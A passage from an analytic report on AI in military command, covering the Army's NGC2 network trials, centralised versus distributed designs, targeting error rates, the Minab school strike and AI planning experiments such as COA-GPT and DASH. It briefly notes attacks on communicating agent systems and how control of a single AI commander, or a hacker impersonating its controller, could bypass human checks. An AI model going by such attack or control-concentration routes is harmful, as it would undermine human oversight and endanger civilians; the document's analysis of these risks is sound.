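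On 5 September, less than two weeks before that trial, the Army's own technology office rated the prototype "very high risk" in a memo. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), the office warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting access to the platform unnoticed. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some outside companies' applications had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

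Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security problems.

These replies are reasonable, since prototypes are reviewed to find their faults. But they don't resolve the most serious finding, which was about access. Joining the data is easier than controlling who can see it, and a system that shows all of it to every user has probably made a stolen tablet much more dangerous than before.

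The Army tested NGC2 under attack in a May 2026 exercise called Ivy Mass. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* describes eleven teams of friendly hackers and a dozen powerful jammers working against the division. The jamming was real except for GPS jamming, which domestic rules required the Army to simulate.

Partial jamming worked better than a complete blackout. When a link slowed down instead of failing, soldiers assumed their equipment was faulty, so they spent time troubleshooting and did not switch on the sensors that would have revealed the jamming. The developers are working on algorithms to tell a fault from an attack. Until those work, an AI commander could make the same mistake on a larger scale by planning as if a sector were quiet when its reports simply aren't arriving.

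A larger trial followed in July at Fort Irwin, California. General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, told Axios that the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions was what really worked, and that it helped his troops fire and move faster (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). According to the communications association AFCEA, the Army reported that the trial involved nearly 9,000 soldiers and more than 2,000 fire missions, and that connections were strong despite persistent interference.

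DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, gives a less favorable account. It reports that equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Both accounts could be true, because a network can work overall while individual users lose their connections. Those individual failures still matter for targeting, because the soldier who loses the connection may be the one who can see the target.

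*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that a simulation team loaded the network with message traffic from imaginary units. The team was still developing a way to simulate complex network failures realistically, and hoped to have more of it ready for the next experiment. The trial may therefore also have been easier than a war in how it tested network failures.

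Security had improved by then, at least in procedure. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use. During testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. These measures address the memo's complaint about unchecked applications fairly well. The article doesn't establish that the system now restricts each user to the data they are authorised to see, and it gives no new overall risk rating.

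The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand, starting with I Corps, which covers the Pacific. It hopes to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no schedule for which units would get it when, and no estimate of lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the commander of I Corps said the pace depended on resources he didn't control. Ceder puts the Army's 2027 request at $904 million, while Axios and DefenseScoop say nearly $4 billion. The smaller figure may leave out much of the hardware.

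After a year of trials, one service has a shared battlefield picture that works for one division, though with gaps. This is real progress, but the picture is still far from covering a whole theatre.

### One central system or many linked ones

A "single" system could mean one program in one place with all the data, or many programs that follow common rules. The difference matters in at least six ways.

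| | One central system | Many linked systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to search and compare, but data must travel to the centre and orders back | Quick local reactions; slower agreement across units |
| Consistency | Everyone sees one version | Copies can differ, especially after a broken link |
| Loss of communications | Cut-off units lose the system | Cut-off units carry on with what they have |
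| Hacking | One break-in may expose everything | Smaller losses from each break-in, but more places to break in |
| Shared errors | One mistake reaches every unit | Mistakes may stay local, if the models really differ |
| Power | Whoever runs the centre controls the whole force | Several people must cooperate, or can refuse |

Limited radio capacity is by itself a reason for armies to avoid the fully central design. Live video takes millions of bits a second, while a message giving a truck's type, place and speed, with a confidence level, takes a few thousand bits in total. Software on the drone or at the local command post can do the first analysis and send only the short message, which will often get through when video won't. But headquarters then can't re-examine the video, and may not notice that two messages came from the same sighting.

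Broken links create a problem that better engineering cannot remove. Suppose a missile battery loses its connection at 11:50, and headquarters adds a school to the no-strike list at noon. The battery's software can stop working until the link returns, or it can continue with the old list. Computer scientists have proved, in the CAP theorem, that any database spread over several places faces this choice when its links fail. An army can only decide in advance which failure it prefers. It might let cut-off units shoot down incoming missiles but forbid them to attack buildings.

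If an AI commander relied on local copies, enemy jamming could split it into several commanders for an hour or a day, each with the same orders but different information. Armies already handle this problem with mission command, in which officers are told the commander's aim and decide for themselves how to achieve it. Software copies would interpret that aim more alike than human officers do, which would help them coordinate unless their shared interpretation was wrong.

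Models that are alike also share errors. If two image-recognition models each mislabel one vehicle in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only one time in a hundred, and staff can catch most of the other errors by checking where the models disagree. Two copies of one model will make identical mistakes, so both will be wrong about one vehicle in ten with no disagreement to alert staff. Buying models from different companies helps less than it seems to if the companies trained them on the same pictures.

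Neither design is clearly safer from hacking. Splitting a system up limits how much one intruder can steal, but the parts have to communicate. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) warns that each new database, tool or channel an agent can use is also a new way to attack it. The paper cites experiments in which attacks on systems of communicating agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time where safeguards were inadequate. Agents that work together can also fail without being attacked.

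### Many models behind one screen

Supporters of a joined system can answer most of these objections well by pointing out that one interface can give an officer the convenience of a single system while drawing on many separate models and local copies. Braga and colleagues propose such a design for Brazil's armed forces, though it has not been built. A coordinating agent would break up each request and pass the parts to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data. A person would have to approve anything that affected weapons.

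NGC2 is moving the same way in practice. Its first trial ran only on local devices, and its second ran on both local devices and the cloud, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). In June 2026, the U.S. Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for the whole programme, while each division keeps its own mix of applications and equipment. More than 60 companies supply parts of it.

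This arrangement could still be a single AI commander, as long as its parts share a control loop. It can use several databases and models, but they must all work from the same priorities, including how much risk to civilians is acceptable and which sector gets the last six missiles. The technical case against one giant central computer is strong, but it doesn't apply to having one AI system in command.

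Using several models doesn't prevent control from being concentrated if one office can change the priorities for all of them, or if one company can update the layer they all depend on. Officials told GAO in 2025 that they feared becoming dependent on one supplier for essential command software. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told reporters, according to CSIS, that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for language models and could not easily switch, because connecting a new model to classified networks takes a lot of work. He promised that this would never happen again. Joseph Welch, who oversees the Army's modernisation of command and control, also wants to avoid dependence on one supplier, but told The Washington Times (2025) that there would not be multiple versions of the system. Having a single system makes that dependence harder to avoid. The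 Army can replace a mapping application in weeks, but replacing the common data layer would affect every application that uses it.

Control by a government, or by a few people within one, is a bigger worry than control by a supplier. A general who wants to misuse an army today needs thousands of officers to pass on the orders, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell someone. At level 5, software would do the work of many of those officers, so whoever could set its aims, or a hacker who could impersonate that person, would need far fewer people to agree. Officers could still refuse if some local copies of the software needed separate approval from an officer before firing, but that would slow the system down, and speed is the main reason for building it.

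## Can AI pick the right targets?

With a complete map of the battlefield, a force would still have to decide what to attack. Before it strikes the suspected launcher under the trees, it has to answer four separate questions.

| Question | For the suspected launcher | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is the object what the system says? | Is it a launcher, or a lorry of similar length? | Images, radar and radio signals |
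| Location: is it where the system says? | Is it still at these coordinates, or has it moved behind the ridge? | Sensor positions, clocks and maps |
| Lawfulness: is it a lawful target now? | Is it in military use today, and who is in the nearest houses? | Recent intelligence, the law of war and a judgment about acceptable harm |
| Value: is it worth striking? | Would destroying it protect the port, and does another target need the missile more? | The commander's aim and the state of the campaign |

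Image recognition is used to identify targets. It can also help locate them if the software has the camera's position and direction. It can supply some evidence about whether an attack would be lawful, for example by detecting a playground, but it doesn't assess a target's value. Claims about the accuracy of AI targeting are nearly always about identification alone.

AI that recognises the right kind of object can still endanger civilians. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a group of Russian drones that flew beyond their operators' control in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, guided by AI trained to target fuel canisters. There were canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path, exploded beside three people running for shelter and killed them all. Even an accurate flight would not have made the attack lawful, because a fuel canister may belong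 to an army or to a family with a generator. Moffett thinks that treating every canister as a target probably amounts to a war crime.

### How a 95 percent detector can be wrong five times in six

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector catches 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It therefore flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, or 590 in total:

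share of flagged vehicles that are launchers = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The detector performs exactly as described, yet about five in six of its alarms are false because launchers have a low base rate, meaning they are rare to begin with. Other vehicles outnumber them 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on those vehicles produces more false alarms than correct ones.

Catching more launchers would hardly improve this share. Even if the detector found all 100, only 17 percent of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise the share to 66 percent. Searching where launchers are more common can help even more. If intelligence analysts can point to an area where one vehicle in five is a launcher, about 83 percent of the original detector's alarms there will be correct.

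A second sensor can also help. Suppose a radar with the same error rates checks all 590 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are independent of the camera's. It confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers but only about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so the share of confirmed vehicles that are launchers rises to about 78 percent. However, the two sensors together miss about ten launchers, up from five with the camera alone.

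This improvement depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If the 495 false alarms are decoys with metal frames, which look right to both the camera and the radar, the radar will confirm them all. The share of real launchers then falls back to about 15 percent, and the second sensor adds only false confidence. Even 100 added decoys that fool both sensors as often as real launchers do would lower the share from 78 percent to about 44 percent. A better third check would test something the decoy builders have neglected, such as whether the vehicle has moved in a week or whether a crew ever visits it.

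### Measured accuracy and hidden targets

The best-known comparison of people and software uses Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in that data, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad conditions, such as snow.

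These figures are out of date. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and developers can partly fix poor performance in snow by training the software on more pictures of snow. The figures are also for software and people working separately, whereas Maven's operators confirm or reject what the software flags. A more useful test would measure how well analysts do with and without the software, on the same video and with the same time limit.

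Newer official claims are less detailed. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that AI can sift large datasets faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) gives figures for targets, users and time saved, but none for accuracy. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Ukraine's defence ministry gives a figure of 70 percent for Avengers, but this isn't directly comparable with Maven's 60 percent because the two programs looked for different things in different video.

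None of these figures includes a false alarm rate, which mattered most in the launcher example. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 11 percent of alarms would be correct if the detector caught 60 percent of launchers, and under 6 percent would be correct if it caught 30 percent, as in snow. But with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 75 percent of alarms would be correct even in snow.

Tests may also leave out the hardest targets, which are the well-camouflaged ones. Engineers usually score a detector against video in which people have labelled the vehicles. If a tank is so well hidden that nobody labelled it, missing it does not lower the detector's score. This may partly explain why drone developers give lower estimates than ministries do. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because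 all of them are camouflaged. This is one developer's impression, not a measurement, but developers have little commercial reason to understate what such software can do.

Decoys worked well before AI was involved, so they are not a problem only for software. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukrainian replicas of American rocket launchers, some made of wood, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. However, an enemy who captures a drone can test decoys against its detector until one works, then build hundreds of copies. Human analysts are harder to test this way, and two of them may disagree about the same decoy.

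Weather, camouflage and decoys all affect how well software identifies targets. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes a fictional strike in which the main problem is interpreting what the software identifies. A drone's software recognises trucks at a disused community centre and people loading them with large boxes. It uses the people's size and gait to classify them as men of military age. An analyst then concludes that the boxes probably hold material for attacks. The boxes could contain food even if all the software's labels are correct.

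### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war in Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Parents were on their way to collect their children because the bombing had started. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media later counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead.

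The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, traces the change through satellite images. A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. Anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that the site had changed at least nine years before the strike.

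A preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at Central Command created the coordinates for a Tomahawk cruise missile from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The missile therefore probably went where the officers aimed it, but the database entry was wrong about what the building was, and so about whether it was a lawful target.

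The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database holds thousands of sites, each with a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that in this case that responsibility probably fell to either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, and that the number of targets could have overwhelmed them. Analysts work from records that go back years, and changes to a site may go unnoticed.

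Two reports indicate that the US military had the information it needed before the Minab school strike, but that it was not in the record that officers used. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst saw changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant systems didn't communicate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN account in which a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, but the findings never reached the target database. The two reports may describe the same failure.

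CNN's three sources alleged that the target-development software had alerts prompting staff to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency". If that is right, the failure was more than an oversight, because the software correctly flagged the old intelligence and people overrode the warnings to save time.

Later checks should have caught the error. Targets normally go through legal review and then to a commander, usually one of three-star rank. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that reviewers would also have looked at the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who saw anything odd commonly requested a computer comparison of satellite images. But a reviewer who saw only a recent photograph and an entry describing a military site would have had little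 reason to be suspicious.

As with the two fooled sensors, the checks may not have been independent. The coordinates, the legal advice and the commander's approval could all have depended on one database entry. If that entry was wrong, each reviewer could have approved the same error. An independent review would have had to start from other evidence, such as an internet search or a list of schools.

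### What part AI played in Minab

No published finding shows that an AI system mistook the school for a military building. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti reports that people would have chosen the base as a target in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site was not already on a list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

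But according to the Post, Maven helped propose targets during planning. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on "an AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. If the software built that list from old entries, the mistake was already there, but the software may have made a strike on the school more likely.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also argues, more generally, that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures. A wrong entry does no harm if nobody opens it, but a program that can retrieve every entry for a province within seconds makes old mistakes much more likely to reach an officer and leaves the officer less time for each entry.

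Others put the responsibility on people and institutions. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Fecteau blames flawed intelligence and says that human operators still validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) discusses Minab alongside two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon was working on a plan to prevent civilian deaths until Trump administration officials stalled it in 2025. RUSI says that cuts to the offices responsible for limiting civilian harm probably made the failure worse.

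These explanations are compatible. People left the entry out of date, the Pentagon had weakened some of the institutions that might have caught the error, and the speed of the opening attack left little time to check again. On the public evidence, outdated data and bypassed checks explain the strike better than any fault in AI, but that evidence is too limited to conclude that AI made no difference.

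Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This appears to be the hearing for which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Central Command. The hearing was about military AI in general, so it is evidence of what informed critics fear, but it did not investigate or settle who did what in Minab.

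The Pentagon has not said who approved the target, how highly Maven ranked it, or whether anyone requested a comparison of satellite images. Officials added hundreds of sites to the target set in the weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was among them or had already been in the set for years. It is also unclear whether Israeli intelligence contributed, although Israel says it had no connection with the strike. By late September the Pentagon had not released its investigation, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

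### Whether more AI would have saved the school

The strongest case for AI in targeting comes from the same strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can take in far more information than the people who maintained the list. The walls and entrances were visible in satellite images, and the school even appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters. CNN reported that a surveillance tool did detect the changes, which supports the argument, though it is unclear whether the tool used AI.

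Software that looks for wrong entries also has an advantage over software that looks for launchers, because its false alarms are cheap. Suppose a list holds 13,000 targets, of which 50 have become schools, clinics or homes. A checking program finds 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly questions 5 percent of the rest. It flags about 690 entries, and only 45 of them are real mistakes. As a way to choose what to bomb, a program that is right 6 or 7 percent of the time would be terrible. As a way to choose what analysts should look at again, it is very good, because they can find 45 of the 50 mistakes by reviewing about a twentieth of the list. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

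The US military has moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets.

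These sensible changes address most of what went wrong. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a flagged entry may stay wrong until a person fixes it. The report also doesn't give the number of mistakes the new checks have caught. And a better warning would not have helped if, as CNN's sources described, officials were willing to bypass warnings to start on time. Blocking the strike until somebody has verified the entry would be more effective than another alert, but it would slow the campaign, and commanders might resist it.

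AI could lower the error rate and still hit more wrong targets in total, because faster targeting can let a force strike far more often. If 2 percent of 1,000 strikes hit wrong targets, 20 are wrong. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, 30 are wrong. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have occasional terrible accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. The comparison is fair for a single decision, but better driving software doesn't usually make people drive three times as far. Albergotti grants that automation could, at worst, "make deadly errors at scale". Whether AI reduces civilian harm depends partly on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to launch more strikes.

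### Which questions software answers well

Software identifies objects well when they are in the open, resemble its training pictures and are not decoys. With good sensors and clocks, it also locates objects well, since that is mostly geometry.

AI is better at raising doubts about whether a target is lawful than at settling them. It can check every target on a list for warning signs such as a new wall, a school's website or a conflict between two records. But it can't confirm from outdated data that a building is empty of civilians, and a person still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

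Judging a target's value is what AI does worst, or at least the part of target selection that nobody can yet show it does well. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. There were more than 13,000 strikes in the opening weeks of the war, but nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade.

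That outcome doesn't prove that Maven ranked the targets badly, because perhaps no list of targets could have achieved what the US government wanted from an air campaign. A detector's mistakes can be found by inspecting the wreck, but a mistake about a target's value may take months to appear, and even then people will argue about the cause. Developers therefore have plenty of examples for teaching a program to recognize a launcher, but very few for teaching it to judge which launchers are worth striking.

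## Can AI plan operations and direct forces?

Whether to fire a missile at a launcher depends on the wider plan. Suppose a commander has to keep a port open until a supply convoy docks on Friday. Staff have found six launchers that threaten the port, and the force has eight missiles. Ranking the six launchers would still leave most of the planning to do.

Events have to happen in the right order. Aircraft must jam the enemy's radar before the strike aircraft arrive, and tankers must be airborne before either can fly that far. Supplies have to keep up, because guns that fire faster run out of shells sooner. The enemy will react, perhaps by moving the surviving launchers into the town. The aim may change too. If ceasefire talks open on Wednesday, the government may forbid strikes north of the river, which could make half the plan useless.

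The commander also has to decide how many missiles to keep in reserve. Suppose each missile destroys its target 70 percent of the time. Firing one missile at each of the six launchers destroys 4.2 of them on average. Firing the last two missiles at launchers that already have one coming adds 0.42 (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If two new launchers appear tomorrow, those two missiles would destroy 1.4 of them on average. Keeping two missiles back is therefore better if the chance of two new launchers is above 30 percent (0.42 ÷ 1.4). A program that counts only the launchers destroyed today will fire all eight missiles, because an unused missile adds nothing to its score.

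### From a commander's intent to orders for each unit

The US Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT is a well-documented example of software that turns an aim into orders. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it on a river crossing with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. It works in six steps:

1. Staff enter the mission in ordinary language. Here it was to cross the river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.
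2. They add the terrain, including the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and position.
3. The program combines this with short excerpts from Army doctrine and a rule that every friendly unit must get one command. There are only two kinds of command: go to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack one particular enemy unit.
4. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the text-only tests) writes a plan with a name, an explanation of why it should work and a command for each unit. Other software draws the plan as arrows on a map.
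5. An officer asks for changes in plain language, and the model rewrites the plan.
6. Once the officer approves it, the plan runs several times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, and the software adds up the score.

The score is simple:

score = 10 × (units across a bridge + enemy units destroyed − units that retreat across a bridge − friendly units lost)

A plan that gets 14 units across, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 8 scores 180. A plan that gets 14 across, destroys 5 and loses 1 also scores 180. Most generals would strongly prefer one plan to the other, but the scores are equal because the formula treats one friendly unit as worth exactly one enemy unit. A person chose that weighting before the planning began, and Goldfarb and Lindsay would call the choice a judgment. As published, the formula gives no points for seizing the objective, saving ammunition or sparing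 civilians.

Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average. One of those methods had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. After human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert.

That is impressive for a 2024 model, but some of the tactical ideas came from human feedback. In one comment, a person told the program to split the ground forces into two groups and send them at the enemy's artillery, so part of the final score is due to that person. The enemy was also easy to plan against because its units moved to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

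COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the human expert could redirect units throughout the battle. Directing an operation, unlike planning it, involves changing orders as the battle unfolds. A program that plans in seconds could issue new orders every minute, but a tank company that needs twenty minutes to turn around would never finish carrying one out. Software that directs forces therefore has to switch to a better plan only when the improvement is worth the disruption.

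The Army was still calling COA-GPT experimental in July 2026, when it included the software in an exercise at Fort Irwin. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) quotes its programme manager, Amar Marathe, who considers it a major scientific hurdle to communicate intent to machines across a dispersed team. Officers can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map. This should help them specify where to attack, but it is harder to convey how many losses are acceptable with a drawing.

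### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with people in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of battle management, and military crews then work on simulated problems. A larger experiment, MASH, combined three of these parts.

| Trial | Task | Teams | Speed | Quality |
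|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted against an object | 5 | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid answers; error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Officially similar to people's; some options unusable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete courses of action | 7 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 percent usable for the best tool, 48 percent for people |
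| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 7 | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figures in the first reports |

The speed advantage is clearly real, because practice alone can't explain a drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds, but the trial designs exaggerate it a little. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews in the first trial worked on similar problems first without the tools and then with them, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The same is true of the MASH figure. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who compared results with the tool to his team's own speed a week earlier.

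Quality is harder to judge. After DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to take such factors into account.

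*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley) reports the official finding that AI was as accurate as people in the same trial. That could be true if the human crews also made poor choices. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30 percent of those were invalid, each company would have produced about 90 bad plans per problem, and only an expert would catch the subtle errors.

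DASH 3 seems to show the opposite, with the best tool's plans usable twice as often as people's. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, also says that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. But the release compares the best of several tools with typical human performance and doesn't give the other tools' scores.

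Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most participants had trained for air operations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot parts that the best software retained. The company with the 97 percent score had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its program could use them.

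Some of these conditions are realistic. Officers in a war will face unfamiliar problems while tired and frightened, and software that stores every missile's range will help them. Clean data is less realistic, because much military data is still in incompatible formats. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects, such as an airfield closing. The 97 percent score therefore can't show that developers had solved the cloud problem from DASH 2.

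Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. If each step were right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, all 13 would be right only about 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). This isn't a forecast, since some errors would be harmless and later steps could catch others, but it shows that a high score on one step is weak evidence about the whole process.

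MASH began to test the chain. One company's tool recommended what to do about a target, another's ranked the weapons, and a third's added supporting aircraft and other help. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. A single AI commander would need a common control loop, and this kind of software could become part of it, although exchanging data is much easier than deciding which mission gets the last tanker. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis was continuing but that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

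Another DASH experiment in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command, but evaluators will find it harder to say what share of the answers was right. The release gives no figures for speed or usable plans.

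### Ammunition and the 72-hour air plan

The Air Force's crews worked on problems that last minutes or hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's CSET, examines two slower processes that determine whether a campaign can continue. The study's proposals are untested designs.

The first process supplies shells and rockets to Army artillery. Planners forecast how much each unit will fire, collect reports of what it has left, order more and arrange delivery. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat. Maven already contains the planned targets, so it could forecast demand from them. If it also had data on stock levels, lorries and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date and propose delivery routes in minutes. Without faster resupply, faster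 targeting could make the guns run out of ammunition sooner.

The second process is the air tasking cycle, which produces the daily orders for aircraft across a campaign. It takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flight:

| Hours before the flying day | What staff do |
|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into priorities |
| 60 to 36 | Develop and rank targets |
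| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign aircraft, crews and tankers |
| 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders, including call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times |

The stages overlap because planners start choosing weapons before the target list is final. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft are on standby for it. If a commander wants to hit several dozen targets tomorrow instead of next week, the standby aircraft can't hit them all and the normal cycle is too slow. One of the study's authors saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks repeatedly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

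Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do most of the assignment and scheduling, as it does for parcel delivery companies. They estimate that this step might take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. Software could also write the detailed orders almost automatically. When a target is added late, software could work out how the change affects every other flight, which people can rarely do in time.

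The comparison with parcel delivery works well for calculating aircraft, fuel and time, but less well for anything the enemy influences, because delivery companies don't have to plan for attacks on their depots and vans. The study doesn't suggest handing over the whole cycle, and it leaves out the first stage, in which staff turn guidance into priorities. It also says that AI is unlikely to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably, which is more cautious than the DASH results might suggest.

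According to the study, getting access to data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Individual units keep much of what the planners need in spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, which slows planning and can be dangerous. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's spreadsheet, a fast scheduler using the old spreadsheet will still assign an aircraft to bomb the building.

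### Three designs for an AI-assisted staff

Even good AI tools need an organisation to use them. The US military still uses a staff system with roots in Napoleon's time, with separate sections for work such as intelligence, operations and supply. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a CSIS report (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), compares three possible replacements, called the Networked, Relational and Adaptive staffs. All three are smaller than today's staffs and use AI agents.

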